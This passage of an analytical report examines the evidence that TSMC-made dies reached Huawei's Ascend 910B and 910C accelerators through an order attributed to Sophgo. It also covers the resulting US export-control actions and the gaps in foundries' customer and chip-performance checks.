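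The research firm SemiAnalysis changed its mind about whether SMIC or TSMC made most of Huawei's Ascend dies. A few days after the Bloomberg story, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei relied mainly on SMIC. They thought SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main die and that TSMC's supply was small in comparison. By April 2025, SemiAnalysis held that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies. It added that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both chips, and that every chip they obtained contained TSMC dies.

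In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count dies from both foundries in Huawei's output and say the TSMC dies fit both the 910B and the 910C. Their count supports the existence of an SMIC version, but it is still an analyst's estimate. If SemiAnalysis was right in April 2025, nobody on its list had yet opened an Ascend and found an SMIC processor die.

It is therefore unclear whether the TSMC and SMIC versions differ in size or number of cores. The common comparison of a smaller 32-core die with a larger 25-core die is between two generations of the chip. People took it as a comparison between foundries only because they had attributed the newer generation to SMIC.

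The die in the photographs was credited to SMIC but may have come from TSMC. The research group Epoch AI says the 910C's dies each measure about 665 mm², the same as the photographed die, and that many of them reportedly came from TSMC. An SMIC version would have needed a new layout, which would often change the die's size, so the matching area is some evidence that TSMC made the die. It isn't conclusive, because Huawei could have kept the outline the same so that both versions fitted one package.

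The old attribution also persisted after the finding. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* still stated that chips called 910B "have nothing to do with TSMC".

### The 2025 examination of the 910C

TechInsights at first released its 910C analyses only to some subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the results public on 3 October 2025. This time TechInsights said in its own name that it had examined "multiple samples" and concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies. It also found an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

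Particle News, a news aggregator, identifies the memory as HBM2E. It is a weak source, but other evidence is consistent with its claim. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million memory stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. Epoch AI lists the 910C with 128 GB of memory, so each stack would hold 16 GB. CSET lists 16 GB HBM2E stacks for the 910B. Epoch AI also describes Huawei's stockpile of Samsung memory as largely HBM2E.

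Samsung and SK Hynix said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle News. The teardown doesn't contradict this, because a maker's name on a memory stack doesn't show who first bought it. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Much of it arrived in December 2024, after the US announced limits on such memory but before suppliers had to comply.

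According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently or with more advanced technology. This fits the 910C's design, which holds two 910B dies.

A laboratory can confirm the reply's claim that the dies share a design, but it can't easily check the claim about when TSMC made them. TSMC has the production records, so it is better placed to know, but it also had a strong interest in showing that the supply had stopped.

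The reply also covers only this one die. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has kept using shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including networking switches and a data-centre processor made on a 5 nm process, but they cite no teardown showing that TSMC made them.

China banned dealings with TechInsights in response to these findings. American Affairs writes that the Ministry of Commerce put the firm on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's designs through a third party.

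### How strong each finding is

The table sorts the findings by type of source. "Published" means readers can inspect the underlying evidence, "named" means an identified organisation made the claim, and "anonymous" means the claim depends on unnamed people.

| Finding | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The 910B die has an area of 665.61 mm² and 25 cores | Published | Kurnalsalts' photographs |
| TechInsights analysed a 910B in 2024 | Named | TechInsights |
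| The product was an Atlas 300T A2 card | Press report, source not given | heise online |
| TSMC made the die in the 910B | Anonymous in 2024, named since 2025 | Bloomberg's sources, then TSMC's reply |
| SMIC also made 910B dies | Anonymous, plus analysts' estimates | CSIS's sources, Patel and colleagues |
| Every 910B and 910C obtained by April 2025 had TSMC dies | Analysts' claim, no source given | SemiAnalysis |
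| TSMC made the dies in the 910C samples | Named | TechInsights' statement to Bloomberg |
| The 910C's memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix | Named | TechInsights' statement to Bloomberg |
| The memory was HBM2E | Second-hand | Particle News |
| The 910C uses the die analysed in 2024 | Named | TSMC, in Notebookcheck |

The number of units is small: at least one 910B, several 910Cs and an unknown number held by the US government and others. This hardly affects the main finding, because one genuine 910B with a TSMC die is enough to prove that such dies got into Huawei's products, and an examiner can repeat the measurements at many places on a single die.

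A small sample is much weaker evidence of how common the dies were. If a share p of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, the chance that n randomly chosen units would contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With three units, this chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%, so finding only TSMC dies in three units would still be compatible with more than half of all 910Cs containing SMIC dies. With ten units, that threshold falls to about 26%.

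Even these limits are too optimistic, because the samples were not random. Cards bought at the same time from the same seller may come from one production batch. Huawei could also have used its TSMC dies first and switched to SMIC dies as the TSMC ones ran out, in which case cards from 2024 and 2025 would not represent those built in 2026 well.

### Later Ascend chips

Huawei showed its next model, the Ascend 950PR, on 20 March 2026 alongside the Atlas 350 card, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the 950PR. Epoch AI attributes its processor dies to SMIC's N+3 process but cites no examination of the chip.

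The teardown evidence for N+3 comes from a phone chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies the process, and Ahmad and Wagner reached the same result in their own laboratory six months later. SMIC can therefore make N+3 chips for Huawei, at least at the Kirin's size of about 140 mm².

On 17 March 2026, three days before the 950PR's debut, TechInsights argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the process was new and large dies would have low yields. Huawei seems to have planned for low yields. Epoch AI estimates that the 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, and thinks Huawei made them smaller than the 910C's to improve the yield.

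A simple model gives an estimate of how much a smaller die could raise yield. If defects occur independently at a constant rate D per unit of area, the share of dies of area A without a defect is e^(−AD). CSIS's sources put the yield of SMIC's 665 mm² dies at about 20%. At the same defect rate, a 400 mm² die would have a yield of about 38%. The 950's actual yield could be quite different, because N+3 is a newer process than the one used for the 665 mm² dies.

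The case for SMIC is thus plausible but indirect. Analysts also relied on indirect evidence when they attributed the 910B to SMIC, though they had less reason then to suspect a hidden supply from TSMC. The type of memory in the 950PR is also uncertain. TrendForce calls it in-house HBM in a headline, while Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the slower memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

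## How the die was traced to an order placed by Sophgo

A teardown can show that TSMC made a die, but not who ordered it. The designer chooses the die's markings, so a customer who wants to stay hidden can leave them off or make them meaningless.

Before a foundry can make a chip, the customer has to hand over the complete layout. The foundry turns this into masks, the patterned plates that print each layer onto the wafer. A set of masks works for only one design, so the foundry can connect every wafer with a layout and an order. TSMC's staff could have used TechInsights' photographs and measurements to look for a layout with the same outline and floorplan, then checked which customer had submitted it. TSMC has not explained publicly how it made the match, but this is the obvious way to do it.

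### The match in October 2024

TechInsights released its 910B analysis on 9 October 2024 and, according to Reuters' source, told TSMC about the chip beforehand. On 11 October, TSMC discovered that chips made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). TSMC halted shipments to that customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities.

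The date largely reconciles the conflicting reports of when TSMC alerted Washington, because it is two days after the analysis came out and 11 days, or roughly a couple of weeks, before Bloomberg's story.

TSMC didn't tell Taiwan's economic ministry who the customer was. The ministry could say only that the customer was "an old client", one that TSMC had served since before the 2020 deadline for ending supplies to Huawei. On 23 October, TSMC confirmed that it had contacted the US Commerce Department and said it wasn't aware of any investigation into the company. A few days later, Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo.

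The Commerce Department then went much further than TSMC had. According to GZERO Media's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*, the department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping Chinese customers any chips of 7 nm or smaller that could power AI models. The order took effect on 11 November and applied regardless of who had designed the chips.

### How strong the match is

TSMC has acknowledged a match but has not named the customer. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC said it had told both governments that "one type of its customer's chip" might have gone to a restricted entity or into such an entity's product. That wording ties the problem to a single customer and a single design.

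Anonymous sources told Reuters that Sophgo ordered the die in the 910B. Reuters' sources repeated this in April 2025, after the US government had sanctioned Sophgo. No named person at TSMC or the Commerce Department appears to have said so publicly.

Some retellings confused which chips had matched. Shilov wrote in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910 and that TechInsights had uncovered the resemblance. Reuters' 2025 accounts describe a match between Sophgo's chip and the one in the 910B, which makes more sense, because a resemblance to the original 910 wouldn't show that Sophgo's dies had got into Huawei's newer products. TechInsights also couldn't have made the comparison alone, because it had no access to Sophgo's orders.

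A reader commenting under Shilov's article suggested that Huawei might have innocently bought a minor Sophgo part from a dealer. Sophgo sells ordinary processors and microcontrollers, and an accelerator card contains dozens of chips besides the main one. The suggestion was reasonable in October 2024, when one of Reuters' sources had described the TSMC chip only as one of several in a larger component.

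The idea became much harder to defend a year later, when TSMC confirmed that the die from October 2024 was the one in the 910C. This meant that TSMC had cut off its customer over Huawei's main processor, which a dealer is very unlikely to have stocked as a Sophgo part.

### Sophgo and Bitmain

Sophgo is a chip company that designs its own AI processors and chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor carries out. Che (2025), in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*, describes Sophgo's large premises in a high-tech industrial estate in Beijing, where its neighbours include Loongson, a chip designer that the US has also blacklisted.

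Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment, through Micree Zhan, Bitmain's co-founder and chair. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List* calls Bitmain the largest designer of bitcoin-mining chips. The ministry's remark about an old client would fit a company from this group, but also many other TSMC customers.

Both companies have denied doing business with Huawei. Reuters quoted Sophgo as saying it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". Sophgo also said that the Commerce Department's investigation had nothing to do with it. According to Shilov, Sophgo investigated internally and sent TSMC a report meant to show that it had played no part in any transfer to Huawei.

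This denial is broader than those of TSMC and Huawei, because the word "indirect" covers sales through a third company. It is also hard to reconcile with the match. But Sophgo's report to TSMC isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Sophgo denied ordering the die or gave another explanation for how Huawei got it.

### What happened between Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC made the die for a customer that several anonymous sources identify as Sophgo, and TechInsights found the same die in Huawei's products. Both points are fairly well documented, but much less is known about how the die got from TSMC to Huawei.

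TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* states as fact that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC. It says Sophgo then passed the designs to TSMC, and it attributes this account to Reuters. But the account doesn't appear in Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. Reuters' sources said that the chips matched, and they didn't describe how Sophgo had obtained the design.

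Even so, the design almost certainly came from Huawei. CSET noted that the 910B's cores resemble those in Huawei's original 910, and Sophgo is very unlikely to have independently designed a chip that suited Huawei's next accelerator. The layout must therefore have gone from Huawei to Sophgo or to somebody acting in Sophgo's name.

What Sophgo knew is less certain. The simplest explanation is that it knowingly ordered the dies for Huawei. It might instead have submitted the layout for a third company without being told whom the dies were ultimately for, or someone at Sophgo might have arranged the order without management's approval. Either would make its denial more honest, but in both cases Sophgo must have asked few questions about a very large AI processor that it was ordering in great numbers.

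The physical route is also unclear. A foundry normally sends finished wafers to the packaging company the customer chose. There is no public account of who received these wafers, who joined the dies to the memory or how the money moved. Shipping and payment records would show this, and the investigators may well have them.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) therefore went further than the evidence supported when it called TSMC's customer a "Huawei shell company" in a letter to the Commerce Department. A shell company has little or no business of its own, a description that would fit PowerAIR better than Sophgo, which has offices and products.

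### PowerAIR and other companies

TSMC reviewed its clients after the Huawei discovery and then dropped PowerAIR, a Singaporean company. Three people told Che that the review had exposed a potential breach of US export controls. Che called PowerAIR the second company to be publicly linked to the case.

The company registered in Singapore in September 2023. Its main activities were listed as engineering design and consultancy, and its office address was in a downtown skyscraper. Che couldn't find a website, telephone number or email address for it. These are common warning signs of a front company, though a small consultancy could have the same profile.

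The evidence that PowerAIR supplied Huawei is much weaker than the evidence against Sophgo. None of Che's sources described what PowerAIR had ordered, and nobody has reported a match between one of its chips and a Huawei product. PowerAIR didn't exist before September 2023, so it can't be the old client that the ministry described, and it can't have ordered any of the dies that TSMC made before then. It could have taken over some of the orders later or bought a different chip, but both are guesses.

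TSMC's closer scrutiny of Chinese clients also affected the AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex, according to one of Che's sources. The source didn't accuse the three of passing anything to Huawei, and the scrutiny alone doesn't suggest they did, because TSMC had good reason to be careful with any Chinese company that designed AI chips.

### The Entity List additions of January 2025

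On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding Sophgo and PowerAIR to the Entity List, and the listings took effect the next day. The announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), also covered the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

Press accounts differ on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 14 or 25 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Both numbers are correct, because BIS issued two rules that took effect on the same day. The first, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), deals with Sophgo. The second, in the Federal Register (2025), is unrelated to the TSMC die.

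| Rule | Chinese entries | Singaporean entries | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophgo rule | 14 | 2 | Sophgo companies, Quliang Electronics, PowerAIR and others |
| Second rule | 11 | 0 | The AI developer Zhipu and related companies (10), a lithography firm (1) |
| Total | 25 | 2 | |

The law firm Thompson Hine also counts 27 companies across the two rules. The figure of 16 in some reports covers only the Sophgo rule, including its two Singaporean entries.

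Half of those 16 entries have a company name or alias that includes "Sophgo" or "Sophon", another name Sophgo uses. They include Sophgo's Singaporean company and units in Beijing, Qingdao, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xiamen. The entry for Quliang Electronics, in Fujian province, includes neither name, and BIS did not explain what part, if any, Quliang had played in the case.

BIS gave the same reasons for all 16 entities. It found that they had supported the development of advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems, that they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not mention TSMC or the 910B in these reasons, or distinguish Sophgo's actions from PowerAIR's.

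A finding that there is a risk of diversion is much weaker than proof that a company delivered goods to Huawei. BIS can list a company if there is reasonable cause to believe it poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote. Reuters went further than BIS when it reported the listing, describing Sophgo as a company whose chip had been "illegally incorporated" into a Huawei processor.

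The listing adds some weight to the anonymous accounts. TSMC had been giving the Commerce Department information for three months by then, so officials probably knew who had ordered the die. They would be unlikely to single out Sophgo and its subsidiaries over diversion to Huawei if TSMC's records showed that someone else had ordered it.

Sophgo and the other listed companies now face the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as Huawei. BIS also attached a designation to each entry that extends this requirement to certain goods made outside the US with American technology. TSMC would therefore need a licence to resume supplying Sophgo with advanced chips, even for a new design that has nothing to do with Huawei.

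### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo by April 2025, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. They said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the case. TSMC said it was cooperating with the department. Taiwan's economy minister said his ministry had not received notice of a fine.

The $1 billion figure comes from the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, so it implies transactions worth $500 million. Reuters also quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. Dividing $500 million by that number gives about $170 per die, so the sources seem to have been counting most of the supply.

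TSMC could be liable even if it knew nothing about Huawei. Heim argued that the die was an AI design that TSMC should not have made for any company headquartered in China. If the die exceeded the performance limits, the order needed a licence whether or not Sophgo meant to keep the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often settles for much less than the maximum penalty. The table compares three penalties for shipments to companies on the Entity List. The figures come from Reuters and from BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) and *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

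| Company | Year | Value of shipments | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (disk drives for Huawei) | 2023 | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | under 28% |
| Applied Materials (chipmaking equipment) | 2026 | about $126 million | about $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (foreign-made goods for Huawei) | 2026 | about $72 million | $36 million | about 50% |

Applied to $500 million of transactions, Bosch's ratio would give a penalty of about $250 million and Seagate's less than $140 million. These comparisons are rough, since a settlement also depends on factors such as whether the company reported the problem itself, as TSMC did.

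Reuters reported that the government had taken no public action against TSMC. The usual first step is a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. Some later accounts nevertheless treated the penalty as if it had already been imposed. In its December 2025 letter, for example, the House Select Committee on China praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" and referred to the "aftermath of that action", but the only source it cited for this was the April report about a possible fine.

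Government announcements show that TSMC had not paid $1 billion by early 2026. When BIS announced the Applied Materials settlement on 11 February 2026, it called the $252 million penalty its second-highest ever. The highest was Seagate's $300 million, so BIS had not imposed a penalty above $252 million on TSMC by that date.

TSMC's own disclosures also suggest that it had not reached a settlement. In its annual report for 2025, published in spring 2026, TSMC listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and wrote that it was still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents. The investigation could still have been open, since one that hasn't led to charges might not count as a legal proceeding, but TSMC could hardly have left out a settlement of this size.

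There is no sign of a penalty since then either. In August 2026, Alper reported for Reuters that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had written to the Commerce Department about "the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo exploited". The report doesn't mention action against TSMC. In November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended their record on chip smuggling in a joint statement and said that monetary penalties for export violations had reached new highs. They didn't mention TSMC, although a record fine would have been an obvious example.

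As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commerce Department charging TSMC, settling with it or closing the investigation. TSMC could still be penalized. Applied Materials settled only in 2026 over illegal shipments it made in 2021 and 2022, and TSMC's shipments to Sophgo were more recent, continuing until October 2024.

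## Why the foundry's checks missed the orders

TSMC had the complete layout of the die it made, but it matched its customer's chip to Huawei's only after TechInsights had taken apart a 910B. US rules forbade the order because the dies were going to Huawei and, from November 2023, also because a processor this fast needed a licence for any customer in China. For the order to go through, TSMC's checks had to miss both who the real buyer was and how fast the chip really was.

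### What a foundry had to check in 2023 and 2024

Many US export rules depend on what a company knows about the buyer and use of its goods. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a company should first look for red flags, which are unusual circumstances suggesting that the goods may be headed for a forbidden buyer or use. If it finds none, it can rely on the customer's statements and has no general duty to "go behind" them.

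If the company finds a red flag, it has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. It may proceed if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the deal or take the matter to BIS, usually by applying for a licence.

The guidance also limits how far a company can protect itself by staying ignorant. For example, a company can't have its sales staff tell customers not to discuss what a product is for. A single employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

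Most of the listed red flags apply to any industry. They include a customer with little or no business background and an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. These signs can expose a crude front company but are much less useful when an established chip designer orders a chip. A search of the Entity List would not have helped either, because BIS did not add Sophgo until January 2025.

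The performance limits of October 2022 made foundries' checks harder, because foundries now had to know how fast a chip designed by someone else would be. That month, BIS (2022) offered a model certificate that companies could use alongside other measures in their checks, but such a certificate is reliable only if the company that signs it is.

BIS (2023) then added a technical warning sign, Red Flag 19, which took effect on 17 November 2023. It was meant to help foundries spot a likely AI chip whatever the customer claimed about its performance. The flag applied if a foundry knew that all of the following were true:

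- It was making the chip at a plant that produced advanced-node chips.
- The customer had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
- The finished product would contain more than 50 billion transistors.
- The product would also contain HBM.

The guidance gives foundries two ways to count transistors. The quick one is:

Estimated transistors = transistor density of the process × die area

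This estimate can be much higher than the true transistor count, because designers don't fill a whole die at maximum density. If the estimate is still below 50 billion, the foundry can stop there. For close cases, it can run standard design software on the chip's layout file (GDS) to get a better count. If it knows that several dies will share a package, it should add up the counts for the dies it makes and can ignore the rest.

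Red Flag 19 only required a foundry that noticed it to investigate. The foundry could go ahead without a licence if it determined that the chip was below the performance limits. The flag also depended on where the customer had its headquarters, so it would not have covered an order from PowerAIR, the company TSMC dropped after its review, if PowerAIR really was run from Singapore. Most companies outside China could buy controlled chips without a licence at the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

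### BIS's diagnosis

The preamble to BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), describes weaknesses in foundries' checks that closely fit this case. It discusses foundries in general and does not recount TSMC's dealings with Sophgo, but BIS published the rule on the day the Sophgo listing took effect.

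The basic problem was that customers could misstate how fast their chips were, and foundries had difficulty checking. A CSIS analysis co-written by Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, reaches the same conclusion. Lin probably knows how these checks worked in practice, but may also be inclined to see the foundry's side.

BIS also concluded that the threshold in Red Flag 19 was too high, because a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. Under these limits, a data-centre chip falls in the stricter tier at a total processing performance (TPP, the US rules' measure of computing power) of 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, the largest die that meets both conditions is 1,600 ÷ 5.92, or about 270 mm².

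A commonly quoted density for TSMC's original 7 nm process is 91 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 270 mm² die holds about 25 billion transistors, half the number needed to trigger the flag. Such a chip is realistic. Nvidia's A100, made on the same process generation, has a performance density of about 6.0, so a processor a third of its size with the same performance density would qualify.

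Packaging created another gap in the checks, because a foundry may never see the finished product if the customer sends its dies to an outside packaging company. The foundry can't be sure whether the package will hold one die or several, or whether it will include HBM. BIS warned that a customer could order a die just below the transistor threshold and have it built into a product that exceeds the performance limits.

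This matters for the Ascend chips because the 910C contains two of the dies. A foundry would have had to count the transistors in both if it knew about the second die, but otherwise it would have counted only half of the processor's transistors.

Even a foundry that did the packaging itself could face a legal obstacle. BIS understood that contracts could bar foundries from analysing confidential material such as design files. Yet its 2023 guidance suggested using one such file, the GDS file, to settle close cases. The foundry needs this file to make the chip, but its contract may not allow it to use the file to study what the chip does.

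Such contracts have an ordinary commercial reason. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, which need to trust that it won't examine their designs for other purposes. It isn't publicly known whether TSMC's contract with Sophgo contained such a clause. A company that agreed to one specifically to avoid learning bad news would be close to the deliberate ignorance that BIS's guidance forbids.

BIS added that a design file can be hard to interpret even when the foundry is allowed to read it. One reason is that TPP depends on how many multiplications the chip performs per second. An engineer may be able to count the multiplying units in a layout, but TPP also depends on the clock rate, and running the same chip at half the clock rate halves its TPP.

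### The Ascend die and the thresholds

Public figures for the 910B give a rough idea of what TSMC's checks would have found. The die area is the least certain of these figures. CSIS gives it as 665.61 mm². No public measurement confirms that this applies to TSMC's version, but the reported size of the 910C's dies makes it a reasonable estimate.

The result also depends on transistor density. Nvidia reports 54.2 billion transistors on the A100's 826 mm² die, or about 66 million per square millimetre. This is well below the process's theoretical maximum of 91 million, as expected for a finished product.

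| Assumption | Transistors per mm² | Transistors on a 665.61 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted density of TSMC's original 7 nm process | 91 million | 61 billion |
| Density at which the die reaches the threshold | 75 million | 50 billion |
| Average density of Nvidia's A100 | 66 million | 44 billion |

The quick method puts the die well above the threshold. It would fall below only if TSMC's version was smaller than about 550 mm². TSMC made the original Ascend 910 on N7+, which is denser than the original 7 nm process and would give an even higher figure.

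The true count is much harder to estimate. The A100's average density probably gives too low a figure, because the 910B has a lot of cache, and memory cells are packed more tightly than most other circuits. At six transistors per memory cell, the 192 MB of shared cache needs about 9.7 billion transistors. The cells would take up roughly 43 mm², not counting wiring or control circuits. If the other 622 mm² had the A100's average density, the whole die would contain about 50 billion transistors.

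That estimate could easily be wrong by several billion in either direction, so the die may have been slightly above or below the threshold. The quick method would have given TSMC a reason to look more closely, but TSMC might then have cleared the order after a proper count from the layout. It is therefore hard to say that TSMC ignored Red Flag 19, especially as the flag also required knowledge of the HBM. TSMC's engineers could probably have inferred the HBM from the layout, because a processor needs special circuits to connect to it, but only if they were looking for those circuits.

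The performance limits give a much clearer answer. CSET lists a peak speed of 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the fastest 910B:

TPP = 400 × 16 = 6,400

The total processing performance of 6,400 is a third above the 4,800 threshold that puts a chip in the stricter tier whatever its size, so the uncertainty about the die's area doesn't affect the tier. Using the area from CSIS, the performance density is 6,400 ÷ 665.61, or about 9.6, also well above the limit of 5.92.

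Some 910B models have only 20 of the die's 25 cores switched on. At the same clock rate, their TPP would be 5,120, still above the 4,800 threshold. Unless Sophgo's version ran much more slowly, TSMC needed a licence to make the die for a Chinese customer after 17 November 2023. Before that date, whether it needed one also depended on the chip's interconnect speed, though the ban on supplying Huawei applied throughout.

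A data-centre processor of this size fell outside both tiers of the 2023 rules only if its peak 16-bit speed was below about 133 trillion operations per second, a third of the fastest 910B's, so any understatement of the speed had to be large. TSMC and Sophgo have not published the figures Sophgo supplied, so it isn't clear whether Sophgo understated the speed, described the chip's purpose falsely or did something else.

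The two calculations therefore support BIS's diagnosis. The processor far exceeded the performance limits, but the warning sign meant to reveal such processors was ambiguous.

### Whether TSMC should have noticed

According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, Huawei obtained the chips by deception and TSMC did not know it was supplying Huawei. Others think TSMC had enough warning. Shortly after the teardown became public, Patel and colleagues blamed TSMC's "weak end customer checks" and wrote that Huawei had secured thousands of wafers through Sophgo, its affiliate Bitmain and many other established Chinese design firms.

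They gave no evidence in the article for the claim about other firms. If it is right, TSMC's problem went beyond one dishonest customer.

TechSpot accepts that TSMC couldn't have known the chip was going to Huawei, but argues that the order should still have raised suspicions. The chip was a complex and expensive AI part, and the customer was a small company known mainly for its ties to Bitmain.

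This argument has some force, but Sophgo designed its own AI processors, so an AI chip was within its line of business. The size of the die is better evidence. Lithography machines of the kind used for these chips can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, and the 910B's die takes up more than three-quarters of that. Few products other than data-centre processors justify such a large and expensive die.

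The quantity should have stood out even more. Outside estimates put the total supply at two to three million dies. By comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped one million H20 processors, its model for the Chinese market, in 2024, according to CSIS. A company selling AI processors on this scale would be one of the largest suppliers in China, and its products should have been easy to find in data centres. TSMC could have asked where Sophgo's processors were without reading a design file or breaking a confidentiality clause.

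Heim, the RAND researcher, said TSMC should not have made the die for a Chinese customer, particularly because of the risk that it would be diverted to a restricted company such as Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

#### The resemblance to an earlier Huawei chip

TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, whose cores resemble those of the 910B. Tom's Hardware thought the 910B's design was distinctive and doubted that an intermediary could pass it off. If the design was that distinctive, somebody at TSMC should have recognised it.

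Tom's Hardware also reported that TSMC had caught Huawei trying to order the 910B through a proxy and had refused the work. That account must be incomplete, because TSMC kept making the dies until October 2024.

The resemblance may have been less obvious inside TSMC. The company had to keep its customers' designs confidential, so engineers who worked on Huawei's order in 2019 may never have seen Sophgo's. But if an engineer did see both and recognised the cores, TSMC could have had a legal problem even if that engineer told no one, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company.

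#### How much TSMC could check for itself

Reports on the stricter US rules of November 2026 give some idea of how foundries checked performance until then. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says that foundries could no longer assume a design's performance from the customer's specifications. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a more active process in which TSMC could check the computing power and other technical features of certain Chinese designs.

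Both reports could be true if TSMC examined some designs and relied on specifications for others, but neither shows what TSMC did with Sophgo's order. TSMC may have built up its technical checks only after the Huawei discovery, in which case they are weak evidence of what it could do in 2023. Still, they make it harder to argue that a foundry cannot test a customer's figures.

Some evidence suggests that US officials regarded TSMC as a victim. TSMC reported the match to the US government, and three months later BIS put TSMC on a list of packaging companies whose transistor counts BIS would accept. But BIS could hardly have built a workable system without the world's largest contract chipmaker, so the listing is weak evidence that officials were satisfied with TSMC's past conduct.

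The case that TSMC was deceived is much stronger for the buyer's identity than for the chip's performance. Sophgo was a real company with its own products, and nothing on the public record shows that TSMC knew of Huawei's involvement before October 2024. But TSMC knew the process, the die area and the number of dies it was making, which together were reason enough to ask what the chip could do.

It is not known whether TSMC asked. If it did, it may have received false specifications or a plausible story about Sophgo's plans. Under the guidance, a satisfactory explanation was enough to resolve a red flag, so a careful compliance officer could have followed the procedure and still approved the order.

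### Checks that depend on the customer

The orders got through mainly because the customer controlled much of the information TSMC needed to judge them. The table shows the source of each piece of information and how far a foundry could verify it.

| Information | Main source | Could the foundry verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who would end up with the chips | Customer | Only partly, through ownership records, site visits and market research |
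| Peak speed and purpose | Customer | Partly, from the layout, if the contract allowed it |
| HBM and number of dies in the package | Customer or packaging company | Yes, if the foundry did the packaging |
| Process node | Foundry | Yes |
| Die area | Foundry | Yes |
| Number of wafers | Foundry | Yes |

Forms and certificates work well against honest mistakes, because a designer who has misunderstood the performance formula may notice the error when filling one in. They also make lying riskier, since a false statement can be used against the company that signed it. But they can't stop a customer that is willing to lie and expects to gain more than it risks. Another signed statement from that customer adds little unless the foundry can check it against information the customer doesn't control.

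The foundry loses revenue, and possibly a client, when it refuses an order. If the rules let it rely on the customer's word unless something looks wrong, it has little commercial reason to look hard. The threat of a large penalty gives it a reason, but only if it expects someone to discover the violation.

TSMC's position as a chokepoint let the US government control who could obtain advanced chips in quantity, but the checks made poor use of what TSMC could observe directly. Even if Sophgo misdescribed the chip's speed on a form, TSMC could see that it had ordered very large 7 nm dies in great numbers.

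BIS similarly concluded that controls would work better if they were based on the process node, which the foundry can verify immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together. The later rules presume that advanced chips are controlled unless an approved source shows otherwise.

A foundry's own measurements, such as transistor count, are harder to falsify but less precise. Transistor count is only a proxy for computing power, because designers also use transistors for other things, such as cache and graphics. A threshold low enough to catch every powerful AI chip will also catch some harmless ones. A regulator that relies on these measurements must therefore either miss some controlled chips or burden some innocent customers.

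## How many dies reached Huawei, and what that did to estimates of Chinese production

TSMC's wafer records would show how many dies it made for the Sophgo order, but neither TSMC nor the US government has published them. The public figures therefore come from analysts and unnamed officials. Those figures rose steeply in the six months after the news broke.

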